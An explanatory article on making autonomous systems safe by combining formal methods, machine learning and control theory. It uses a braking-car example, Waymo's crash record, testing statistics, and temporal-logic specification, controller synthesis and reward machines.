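# Formal Methods, Machine Learning and Control Theory for Safe Autonomous Systems

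## What are the basic ideas from formal methods, machine learning and control theory?

An autonomous system, such as a self-driving car, drone or warehouse robot, senses its surroundings and chooses its actions without a person directing each one. Designers increasingly train parts of these systems on data, because nobody knows how to write by hand a program that, for example, recognises a pedestrian in a camera image. The trained parts often work well, but it is hard to predict what they will do in situations no one has tested. Researchers from three fields work on this problem. Control theory is the engineering discipline of steering physical systems. Formal methods are mathematical techniques, first developed for hardware and software, for stating requirements exactly and proving that a design meets them. Machine learning builds functions from data or from trial and error.

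### The feedback loop

People in all three fields picture an autonomous system as a loop. The lecture notes *Introduction*, from a course on feedback control, give the example of balancing a stick on an open hand. The person sees which way the stick leans, decides where to move and moves their hand, which changes the lean they see next. If the person's eyes are shut, the stick soon falls. Engineers call this cycle of sensing, deciding and acting a closed loop. In an open loop, the system acts without taking account of the results of its actions.

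The notation is short. The state is the list of numbers that describe the system at one moment, such as position and speed. The dynamics are the law, written f, that gives the state one time step later:

next state = f(state, action, disturbance)

The disturbance stands for whatever the machine does not choose, such as a gust of wind or a slope in the road. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) also includes the model's own error in this term, which is convenient when the model comes from data. The controller, usually called a policy when it is learned, is the rule that picks the action: action = π(state). Real machines have sensor readings rather than the state itself, so π often has to work from measurements or an estimate of the state. Putting π into f gives the closed loop, next state = f(state, π(state), disturbance), where the disturbance is the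 only remaining input. Most proofs about autonomous systems are about this closed loop.

### A braking car

A car drives in a straight line towards a stopped obstacle. Its state is the distance d to the obstacle in metres and its speed v in metres per second. Its action is the acceleration a, and its brakes can slow it by at most b = 6 m/s². The distance shrinks at rate v, and the speed changes at rate a. The car must never reach d = 0. This is a stock example, and *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) models a vehicle with the same two equations. The braking limit matches *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which lists 6 m/s² as the maximum deceleration among the parameters of UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping.

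If the car makes a decision ten times a second, f works out as follows, so long as the car does not come to rest within the step:

new d = d − 0.1v − 0.005a

new v = v + 0.1a

Full braking from speed v takes v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the car needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) that is 33.3 m, and doubling the speed quadruples the distance. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) uses the same expression in a safety condition proved with the theorem prover KeYmaera. The condition also has a term, Vv/b, for an obstacle that moves towards the robot at up to speed V while the robot brakes. The term is zero here because the obstacle stands still, but a pedestrian walking towards the car at 1.5 m/s would add 5 m at 20 m/s.

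### Control theory

A control engineer starts from the dynamics and looks for a feedback law, a controller that gives the closed loop a desired property such as stability. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the companion page to a control textbook, defines a stable system as one in which bounded disturbances give bounded errors. Feedback can stabilize even a system that would fall over by itself, like the stick. But a badly chosen law can make a stable system unstable, and any law passes some sensor noise into the motion.

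In control theory, a system is safe if its state stays within its limits at all times. A stable system can still be unsafe. For example, a cruise control that holds 20 m/s despite hills and headwinds is stable, but it will drive the car into the obstacle at that speed. It is also not enough for the state to be within the limits now. A car 20 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s has not hit anything, but it can no longer avoid a collision. As Schoellig and colleagues explain, safety requires an invariant set, which is a set of states that the system can stay inside forever, and every state in the set must respect the limits. For the braking car, the states with d > v²/(2b) form such a set.

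To show that a closed loop has one of these properties, engineers look for a certificate, a function of the state that meets conditions sufficient to guarantee the property. The classical certificate of stability is the Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that decreases at every step until the system comes to rest at the intended state. Barrier functions are the corresponding certificates for safety. Certificates are useful because engineers can check a condition on single steps and draw a conclusion about endless trajectories. However, they must know the dynamics, at least up to a bounded error.

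### Formal methods

A formal analysis takes a model of the system and a specification, which is a requirement written precisely enough for a machine to check. For the car, the specification is "always d > 0". Engineers usually write such requirements in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". A parked car satisfies this specification, which is why Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, distinguish safety requirements (bad things never happen) from liveness requirements (good things eventually happen). A useful specification normally contains both.

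Verification means proving that a system meets its specification in every case the model allows. Suppose the car approaches at a steady 20 m/s, checks its distance every 0.1 s, and brakes fully from the first check that finds d at 36 m or less. It travels 2 m between checks, so it is still more than 34 m away when it brakes, and it needs 33.3 m to stop. The rule is therefore safe from all of the infinitely many starting distances beyond 36 m. If the threshold were 35.3 m, a car that passed one check at 35.31 m would not brake until the next check, at 33.31 m, and would hit the obstacle. Verification can return a run like this, called a counterexample, instead of a proof.

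Falsification searches for counterexamples without attempting a proof. With the threshold at 35.3 m, only one starting distance in sixty leads to contact, so fifty runs from random distances would all avoid contact about 43% of the time. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) stress in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that finding no counterexample does not guarantee that none exists. Practical methods search less blindly than random sampling. Corso, Moss and colleagues, in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, review algorithms that run a system in a simulator, without using knowledge of its internal workings, and look for disturbances that make it fail. They treat estimating the probability of failure as a separate task.

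Synthesis instead constructs a controller from the specification, so that the controller is correct by design. At each check, the car may wait to brake only if it could still stop in time by braking at the next check, so d − 0.1v must exceed v²/(2b). The car must brake when d is at most v²/12 + 0.1v. At 20 m/s this threshold is 35.33 m, about 3 cm more than the one that failed. If no controller can meet the specification, a synthesis tool may return evidence of that, as it would for the car that starts 20 m away at 20 m/s.

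Systems much more complex than this example are hard to verify by hand, so engineers use software. Model checkers explore every possible execution of a model with finitely many states. A car has infinitely many states, so engineers first build an abstraction, a simpler model chosen so that results about it also hold for the original. Other tools compute the reachable set, all the states the system can get to from given starting states, and check whether any of them is forbidden. Theorem provers use induction to show that if the system is safe at one decision, it stays safe until the next, and so on without end. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) uses KeYmaera's successor in this way to prove that a car on a single-lane highway avoids collisions on trips of any length if it obeys certain constraints on its control.

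Such a tool is sound if it reports that a requirement holds only when it does. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) defines a complete tool as one that never answers "unknown" and never reports a violation where there is none. A verifier that rounds the car's braking distance up from 33.3 m to 35 m is sound because it never approves an unsafe rule, but it is incomplete because it cannot confirm the 36 m rule, which is safe. Many practical tools give up completeness on purpose because rough bounds are much faster to compute than exact ones.

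Whichever tool is used, its result applies only to the model. On a wet road where the brakes manage only 5 m/s², the car needs 40 m to stop, so under the 36 m rule it hits the obstacle at between 6 and 8 m/s, even though every step of the proof is correct. This difference between the model and the world in which the system runs is called the model gap, and it can arise before anyone builds a vehicle. Prebet and colleagues found that the written specification and the training simulator in a published case study did not agree, and that controllers trained in the simulator had numerous unsafe cases.

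### Machine learning

Machine learning produces a function that fits data or scores well on a given measure. In supervised learning, the data are examples paired with the right answers, such as camera images labelled with the true distance to the car ahead. Imitation learning treats an expert's recorded actions as the right answers. In reinforcement learning, the algorithm uses a reward instead of right answers and improves a policy by trial and error, mostly in simulation. None of these methods needs the system's dynamics in written form, which is a major convenience.

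The function is usually a neural network, which is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by adjustable weights, adds them up with a constant, and passes each sum through a fixed nonlinear function called an activation function. The most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is max(0, x), so negative sums become zero and positive sums pass unchanged. Two ReLU units are enough for a crude braking controller. One computes max(0, 42 − d), where d is the distance to the obstacle in meters, the other computes max(0, 36 − d), and the braking command is the first minus the second. The command is 0 when d is more than 42, rises steadily to 6 as d falls to 36, and stays at 6 after that. In practice, training sets numbers like 42 and 36 through many small adjustments, each of which reduces the error on some of the examples. A network with enough units can approximate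 very complicated functions.

A good fit means that a model performs well on examples, normally on average over many of them. Liu and colleagues point out that a network's possible inputs are effectively infinite, so no test set covers them, and a network that does well on a large sample may still fail on new cases. The problem is worse when conditions change between training and use, which is called distribution shift. For example, a braking controller trained on summer roads has no data about ice. In their overview of methods, Schoellig and colleagues list the closed-loop guarantee of model-free reinforcement learning as "none intrinsic", so any guarantee for such a policy has to come from something added to it.

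### Worst-case and probabilistic guarantees

A guarantee can be worst-case or, more weakly, probabilistic. A worst-case guarantee holds for every disturbance within stated bounds. If the brakes always deliver at least 5 m/s², the car can start braking 42 m from the obstacle and never hit it. A probabilistic guarantee limits how often failure occurs. If the brakes deliver less than 6 m/s² on one approach in ten thousand, the car can keep the later threshold of 35.33 m and will collide on at most one approach in ten thousand.

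Researchers disagree about whether to aim for worst-case or probabilistic guarantees. A worst-case bound that allows for ice, with braking of perhaps 1 m/s², would make the car brake 202 m from every obstacle in every season, which would make it impractical. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, argue that this caution, together with computation that can grow exponentially, makes worst-case proofs infeasible for machines in open environments. They propose that developers prove the failure rate is below a threshold and then keep lowering the threshold. The figures they cite include 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft and 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle goods. Their argument is strong for city traffic but weaker for a machine in a fenced-off warehouse, where tight bounds are realistic. A probabilistic guarantee also depends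 on the probabilities being right, and they are hardest to estimate for rare events. They can also change with the season, so an event that occurs in one approach in ten thousand may occur in one in fifty by January.

### Where learning enters the car

Learning can be used in three places in the braking car, and it causes a different difficulty in each. The first is perception, where a network may estimate d from camera images and the controller acts on that estimate. If the network overestimates every distance by 10%, the car with the 36 m rule starts to brake at 32.7 m or less and hits the obstacle every time, although the proof of the rule is still valid.

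Engineers can also learn the model by fitting the braking strength, or a correction to the textbook equations, to recorded drives. The model's error carries over to any threshold they derive from it, so they need a bound on that error.

Finally, the controller itself may be a network that maps distance and speed directly to a braking command. Its formula is then fully known, including every weight, and for the two-unit network above one can see from the formula that full braking begins at 36 m. With thousands of units, the formula is too complex to read this way, and a verification tool has to check whether the car stops in time.

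## Why combine the three instead of relying on one?

An engineer could try to build the braking car's controller with machine learning, formal methods or control theory alone. The argument for combining them is that each one alone fails on a real road for a different reason, and one field often has what another lacks. The main argument against is that companies have put driverless taxis on public streets without a proof of safety, and the largest of these companies now has a good safety record.

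### Where each field fails alone

A policy from model-free reinforcement learning carries no guarantee of its own, as Schoellig and colleagues noted. One reason is that training maximises an average score. Suppose the reward gives the car one point for each second it saves and deducts 1,000 for a collision. A policy that brakes late, saving two seconds on every approach but colliding on one in a thousand, gains two points and loses one on average, so it scores higher than a policy that brakes earlier and never collides. Even if the designer raises the penalty to a million points, a policy that collides once in a million approaches still scores higher. A collision that rare may also never occur in training, in which case the penalty has no effect.

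Formal methods alone fail when they lack the inputs they need. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a verifier needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove. In the field's classic successes, the system was a circuit or a C program, which engineers know exactly. A neural network is harder to model because it has thousands of parameters or more and may change as new data arrive. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone could even list all the variables that matter in an environment such as rush-hour traffic. The property can also be hard to state. For example, nobody can define mathematically what distinguishes a pedestrian from other objects.

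Formal verification usually handles an unknown environment by modelling more behaviour than can really happen. This is sound, but in traffic it is nearly useless. If the model allows a pedestrian to step out 2 m ahead of the car at any moment, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² may never go faster than √(2 × 6 × 2) = 4.9 m/s, or 18 km/h, even with instant reactions. At any higher speed the verifier returns a counterexample, and nearly all of these describe things pedestrians do not do.

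For some robots there is no model to start from. In *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Methods Join Forces for Reliable Autonomy*, Jansen, Kochenderfer and colleagues give the example of manipulation with a lot of contact, where it is often impossible to derive equations for the motion. Where a good model exists, formal tools can be very powerful. In a talk summarised in the same paper, Clemens Dubslaff described checking the reliability of more than 10¹⁰ variants of an aircraft velocity controller in under two hours on a standard computer.

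Control theory offers proofs about continuous motion, but they may not hold when the real system differs from the model. For example, a cruise control might correct the speed once a second, commanding 1.2 m/s² of acceleration for each 1 m/s of error. If the car responds as the model predicts, each second multiplies the error by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so it soon dies out. But if the engineers measured the response with a heavy trailer attached and the owner has since unhitched it, the car might respond 1.8 times as strongly. The factor then becomes 1 − 1.2 × 1.8 = −1.16, and the car overshoots by more each second until the engine and brakes reach their limits.

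### What each field supplies to the others

Data can supply the missing dynamics. If engineers record many stops and conclude that the brakes deliver between 5.3 and 5.9 m/s², they can use the lower figure in the stopping formula. From 20 m/s the car then needs 37.7 m to stop, far less than under a rule that allows for ice everywhere. The engineers still have to estimate the model's error correctly. In one common method, they choose a set of formulas in advance and fit the weights to data. Schoellig and colleagues warn that the method's error estimates are overconfident when the chosen formulas do not suit the system.

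Control theory gives learning some structure, which reduces the data it needs, and provides certificates for learned policies. It also helps when a network imitates a slower controller that is known to be safe. If the network reproduces a braking threshold to within half a metre, the designer can move the threshold half a metre further from the obstacle, so the system still brakes in time despite the copying error.

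Formal methods let engineers state exactly what the system must do. Seshia and colleagues propose specifying the behavior of the whole car rather than the pedestrian detector, for example that the car keeps a minimum distance from every object while it moves. This requirement is easy to write without mentioning the detector's neural network. They also suggest using counterexamples as training data and having the car check, as it drives, whether the assumptions behind its proof still hold. Jansen and colleagues observe that formal methods are now applied to AI and that formal tools also use AI internally.

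Morteza Lahijanian of the University of Colorado Boulder argues for combining all three fields in the abstract of a talk at Washington University in St. Louis. The framework from Lahijanian's group starts with Gaussian regression, which fits a function to data and estimates how uncertain the fit is at each point. It combines this with finite abstraction and with automata learning, which infers a state machine from examples, and then synthesises a controller. The controller is correct by construction, but only relative to a model learned from data.

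The most serious objection to combining the three is that a proof is only as reliable as its assumptions. If engineers have 95% confidence in their range for the brakes, even a perfect proof that relies on that range cannot give them more than 95% confidence in the car. The combination replaces an unknown risk with a list of assumptions, some of which may be wrong. This is still a gain, because engineers can test an assumption about brakes far more easily than the claim that the car never crashes, but the gain depends on how complete the list is. Seshia and colleagues conceded that engineers had theories for combining verified digital circuits into larger ones, but that nobody yet had such a theory for systems that mix learned and conventional parts.

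### How the programme formed

Seshia and colleagues first circulated their paper in July 2016 for a workshop on AI safety at Carnegie Mellon University. They defined "Verified AI" as the goal of building AI-based systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness against mathematical requirements. Besides the three missing inputs, the challenges they named were developing faster algorithms for training, testing and verification, and finding design methods that produce correct systems from the start. Their proposals included randomised and quantitative methods, which measure how likely or severe a violation is, whereas older tools give only a yes-or-no result.

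*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) called for verifiable designs in safety-critical uses such as self-driving cars. It cited seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, and HACMS, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA to build high-assurance software with formal methods. It also acknowledged that researchers lacked a formal "algebra" for exploring designs of verifiable agents.

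DARPA funded work on learned components from 2017 through its Assured Autonomy programme, and the US National Science Foundation started its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in 2023. Schoellig and colleagues count 30 invited sessions on learning-based control at control theory's main conference since 2016, with 182 papers from over 100 institutions.

Two seminars at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, show how the emphasis moved from mainly theory to real robots. The first, in 2018, brought together machine learning and model checking. The second, in September 2024, which Jansen and colleagues organised, covered AI and formal methods more broadly. One of its five tutorials was about verification in robotics at the engineering company Bosch. Another speaker, Wendelin Böhmer, remarked that most practitioners still preferred model-free reinforcement learning, which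 comes without a guarantee.

### How far testing can go

Proofs are hard, so one alternative is to test the system and bound its failure rate statistically. Suppose the system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Seeing no failures is good evidence against any p that makes this chance less than 5%. The cutoff satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the cutoff is about 3/n. After n trials with no failures, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

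*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this to cars. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If each mile counts as a trial, test cars would have to drive 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

This is the most favourable case, since it assumes that nothing goes wrong. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive to measure its failure rate, and how far it must drive to have an 80% chance of showing that it is 20% safer than human drivers, if it really is.

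| What the fleet must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

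Detecting a 5% improvement in safety would take 215 billion miles of driving. Aircraft would need even more testing. To support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, a fleet would have to fly three billion hours without a failure.

Kalra and Paddock wrote that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" and need other methods as well, including simulation, accelerated testing, mathematical analysis and pilot studies. They expected some uncertainty to remain whatever the method. People often cite these figures in favour of formal verification, but the figures show only that road testing before release cannot settle the question of deaths, not which of the alternatives is best.

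### The case against: Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, is the best evidence that a developer can manage without the kind of proofs this programme seeks. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo decides whether a new version is ready by testing it against acceptance criteria, and it presents the evidence in a structured argument called a safety case. Waymo (2026) calls this a formal safety review, but "formal" here does not mean mathematically proven. Much of the evidence comes from simulation. In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver.

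Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, or about three where human drivers would have had about 58.

The comparison takes Waymo's crashes from the reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, requires from driverless operators. The human figures come from police reports and mileage estimates for the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. It also raises the human count of injury crashes, since NHTSA estimates that about 32% are never reported to the police, but it makes no such correction for serious injuries.

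Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the insurer-funded US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, checked the record by another method in *Rise of the machines*. They read descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Over about 50 million driverless Waymo miles to the end of 2024, they counted 64 crashes that met this test. That is 68% fewer per mile than police records show for human drivers, with an uncertainty range of 60% to 75%. They still relied on Waymo for the mileage, because operators must report crashes but not miles.

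The two studies give very different crash rates for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, less than half of Waymo's estimate, partly because they did not correct for unreported crashes and used whole urban areas. Even against this lower benchmark, the rate for Waymo's vehicles, 0.67, is about 55% lower.

Another argument against relying on proof alone is that a developer who waited for a proof about city traffic might wait a very long time. Waymo cites a RAND study that modelled both releasing cars slightly safer than people and waiting years for much safer ones, and found that the earlier release prevented more harm. However, RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) mentions that public anger over a crash by an immature car could stop the industry. Something similar has already happened to individual companies.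 Teoh and colleagues recall that Uber's programme shut down after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise's after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023.

### What the crash data can and cannot support

The claim about injuries is well supported. In the cities where Waymo has driven a lot, its cars are in far fewer injury crashes per mile than the average human driver. Some of the difference arises because empty cars have nobody inside to be hurt, and Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in their sample were empty. Empty cars cannot explain most of the difference, though, because airbag-deployment crashes, which do not depend on who is in the car, also fell by 82% in Waymo's data.

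Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) objects that the average human driver is too low a standard. The average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it does not make a car safe. A report by the advocacy group Open Plans and the Sam Schwartz Transportation Program compared Waymo with New York's taxis and ride-hailing cars, and concluded that Waymo had a higher rate of crashes that kill or seriously injure someone. City Journal's *Are Autonomous Cars More Dangerous Than Uber Drivers?* disputes this. Waymo had three such crashes in 220 million miles and the New York fleet had 16 in 1.75 billion, and the margins of error overlap. The report also put Waymo's rate of ordinary injury crashes at 0.71 per million miles, compared with 2.15 for the New York fleet. City Journal's argument is stronger. The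 New York fleet's serious-crash rate is also about 23 times lower than the human rate Waymo uses for its own cities, so the two counts probably measure different things.

Deaths are much harder to assess. Teoh and colleagues found none in Waymo's 50 million miles, but at the human rate in their data one would expect only about 1.1 fatal crashes. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none. City Journal counts two fatal crashes in the 220 million miles, and neither person killed was riding in the Waymo. At the same human rate one would expect about five, and a fleet no safer than people would have two or fewer about one time in seven. That is encouraging but weak evidence. Waymo says it has too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths. Its total has almost reached Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure applies only to a fleet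 with no deaths. With two, the total needed under their formula is about 580 million miles.

Results from one city are also weak evidence about the next. When Teoh and colleagues looked at Austin, Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there and had two police-reportable crashes. Its crash rate was 3% above the human rate, but with so few crashes the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and reported 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but this evidence came only after the cars had been on the streets for some time. None of Waymo's current cities gets much snow, and the comparisons exclude freeways. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars had entered closed sections, according to Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë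 pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), an Albanian news report.

Every software update raises the same difficulty. Waymo pools all versions, because splitting the miles would leave too few for each. Suppose one version drives five million miles without a death before the next replaces it. The rule of 3/n then gives an upper limit of 60 deaths per 100 million miles, about 55 times the human figure. A good average also doesn't show that a particular fault is gone. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA is examining whether a software update stopped Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the incidents took place after Waymo said the update was complete, although the company says it has had no citations since March 2026. Passing a stopped bus rarely causes a crash, so the fault barely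 shows in the crash statistics. But the rule against passing is easy to write in temporal logic, and engineers could try to prove that the planning software obeys it once the car has recognised the bus. They would still have to rely on testing to show that the car recognises the bus.

Few other developers can gather evidence on Waymo's scale. If a company flies 50 inspection drones for 500 hours each in a year without a crash, it can claim only that their crash rate is below about 1.2 per 10,000 flight hours. That bound is 120,000 times weaker than the aircraft standard of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. To support a stronger claim, the company has to use simulation or proof, and both depend on how well a model matches the real drone.

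## How is a requirement written down, and how can a controller be built or trained to meet it?

The school-bus rule that Waymo's cars broke is simple in English: when a car reaches a bus with flashing red lights, it must stop and stay stopped until the lights go off. An engineer has to write the rule in a language with an exact meaning before a program can compute a controller from it or a learning algorithm can use it as the goal of training.

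### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats a run of a system as an endless sequence of steps. At each step some basic statements, called atomic propositions, are true and the rest are false. "The robot is at the dock" is an example. A formula joins propositions with "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then" (written →), and with four operators about time:

- X p: p holds at the next step.
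- F p: p holds now or at some later step ("eventually").
- G p: p holds now and at every later step ("always").
- p U q: p holds until q does, and q does come true.

The bus rule becomes G(bus → stopped), where "bus" means that the car has reached a bus with flashing lights.

Manganaris and colleagues give a formula for an office robot:

G F office1 and G F office2 and G(busy → not conference) and F breakroom

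The robot must keep visiting both offices, stay out of the conference room whenever it is occupied, and go to the break room at least once. G F means "infinitely often", because at every step another visit still lies ahead. Reversing the order changes the meaning, so F G dock requires the robot to eventually reach the dock and stay there forever.

No finite recording can show that a robot meets G F office1, since the robot may stop visiting office1 after the recording ends. *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Yin, Gao and Yu, 2024) describes a fragment called co-safe LTL that avoids this difficulty by leaving out "always". Any run that meets a co-safe formula does so after finitely many steps. The paper also describes requirements that LTL cannot express, such as that a robot must always be able to reach a safe area, whether or not it goes there. That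 requirement needs a richer logic because it concerns runs the robot could have taken.

### Signal temporal logic and robustness values

LTL has no metres or seconds in it. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds both. Its basic statements compare a measured quantity with a threshold, and its operators can carry a time interval. A formula for the braking car is

G(d ≥ 2) and F[0,10](v ≤ 0.1)

which requires the car to stay at least 2 m from the obstacle and to come almost to rest within ten seconds.

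An STL formula also has a robustness value, which measures how well a recorded run meets it. At any one moment, the value for d ≥ 2 is d − 2. "Always" takes the smallest value over time, because one bad moment breaks the rule, and "eventually" takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. Suppose the car records successive distances of 12, 7 and 3.5 m. The margins are 10, 5 and 1.5 m, so the robustness value of "always d ≥ 2" is 1.5 m. A positive value means the run meets the requirement, and this run would still meet it if every reading were wrong by up to 1.4 m.

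The value describes only what the car recorded. Those three distances are consistent with steady braking at 1.5 m/s². If the car keeps braking at that rate, the next reading is 1.5 m, the value drops to −0.5, and the car stops less than a metre from the obstacle. Another weakness is that the "and" in the car's formula compares metres with metres per second, so the result depends on how the engineer scales them.

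### Computing a controller from a formula

A robot moves along a corridor 6 m long. The dock occupies the first metre, a shelf the fourth and a stairwell the sixth. The robot has two commands, left and right, and each moves it 1.5 m unless the wall at the dock end stops it. The requirement is G F dock and G F shelf and G(not stairs). In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) describe the standard steps for turning such a formula into a controller. They run these steps in a software tool called Dionysos.

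The engineer first divides the possible states into cells, here six cells of 1 m each. A program then works out, for each cell and command, every cell where the robot might end up. From the third cell, between 2 and 3 m, "right" takes the robot to somewhere between 3.5 and 4.5 m, in either the fourth or fifth cell. The abstraction includes an arrow to each, because the robot could start anywhere in the third cell.

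Next, a program turns the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the run step by step and tracks what remains to be done. The usual kind for LTL is a Büchi automaton, which accepts an endless run if the run passes through a marked state infinitely often. The automaton for this formula needs four states: "shelf next", "dock next", "round complete" (the marked state), and a trap that it enters permanently if the robot reaches the stairs. The program combines the two models by pairing every cell with every automaton state, which gives 24 pairs.

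The program treats these pairs as positions in a game. The controller picks a command, and an opponent picks one of the arrows that the command allows. The controller wins if play passes through "round complete" infinitely often. To solve the game, the program starts from the marked pairs and works backwards, adding every pair from which some command leads into the set whatever the opponent does. It discards any marked pair from which the controller cannot force a return to a marked pair, and repeats the calculation with the rest until it has none left to discard. The winning set consists of the pairs from which the controller can force a visit to a surviving marked pair.

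In the corridor, the winning set is empty. Every command that might bring the robot to the shelf might also leave it one cell short or one cell past, and the opponent always chooses the miss. Yet a controller exists, and smaller cells reveal it. With twelve cells of half a metre, each command moves the robot exactly three cells, unless the wall stops it, and the opponent has no choice left. From the first cell, the robot now goes round like this:

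| Cell | Automaton state | Command |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (dock) | round complete | right |
| 4 | shelf next | right |
| 7 (shelf) | dock next | left |
| 4 | dock next | left |
| 1 (dock) | round complete | right |

In cell 4 the right command depends on where the robot is heading, so the controller needs the automaton state as a memory.

The last step is to run the strategy on the real robot, which measures its position, finds the cell, looks up the command and updates the automaton. The guarantee still holds if every real move has a matching arrow in the abstraction. Since no real robot moves exactly 1.5 m, engineers add arrows to every cell that wheel slip could lead to, which gives the opponent some choices back. This abstraction is sound, but the winning set may be empty only because the cells are too coarse.

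Bayat and colleagues tested the chain on a model of a two-wheeled vehicle. Their tool produced a controller for 97% of the correctly translated requirements it could handle, and every controller met its requirement. The tool needs a deterministic Büchi automaton, in which the current state and input determine the next state, and some formulas, including F G dock, have no such automaton.

Treating chance as an opponent who always picks the worst outcome is cautious. If the robot in the coarse corridor landed in either possible cell at random, it would eventually reach the shelf with probability 1. Engineers who know the probabilities can look for a controller that meets the formula with, say, 99.9% probability. If they know only a range for each probability, they use interval Markov decision processes.

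The opponent's behavior must also be limited, because no controller could guarantee a win if other traffic could do anything. Engineers therefore often write the requirement as "if the environment behaves like this, then the car does that". In *Synthesis of Provably Correct Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles in Urban Environments*, Wongpiromsarn, Karaman and Frazzoli produced a controller that obeys rules on collisions, passing, merging and precedence at intersections in any traffic that meets their assumptions. But if another driver breaks an assumption, the "if" part is false and the whole formula is true whatever the car does, so the requirement no longer restricts the controller.

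### The cost of cells

The braking car has two state variables, so dividing each into 100 intervals gives 10,000 cells. A drone has twelve, three each for position, speed, tilt and rotation rate, and the same division gives 100¹² = 10²⁴ cells. Storing one byte per cell would take a trillion terabytes. The number of cells is then multiplied by the number of states in the automaton, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the length of the formula.

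Yin and colleagues review ways to avoid using the cells. A common method writes the dynamics and an STL formula as constraints in an optimisation problem with whole-number variables, and a solver finds the sequence of actions with the highest robustness value. This is exact for a model without disturbances, but the solving time grows exponentially with the length of the plan. Replacing the "smallest" and "largest" in the robustness value with smooth approximations makes the problem much faster to solve, but the result is no longer exact. Repeatedly planning a short stretch also saves time, but a vehicle that plans only a few seconds ahead may reach a position from which no plan works. The game solution prevents this by keeping the vehicle within the winning set.

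### Training a policy from a formula

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but not cells or equations. Rewarding the corridor robot for being at the shelf would teach it to shuttle back and forth near the shelf and ignore the dock. Instead, the learner can observe both the robot's position and the automaton's state, and receive a reward when the automaton reaches "round complete". A reward machine, which generalises this, is a finite-state machine that gives rewards on chosen transitions, so the designer can also add a small reward for reaching the shelf when the shelf is due.

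No deterministic Büchi automaton can express F G dock, because it cannot detect when the robot's final stay at the dock has begun. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) handles such formulas with an automaton that gives the learner an extra action, which declares that the robot will stay at the dock from then on. If the robot later leaves, the automaton enters a trap state. The learner therefore has to find out when the robot can stay at the dock permanently.

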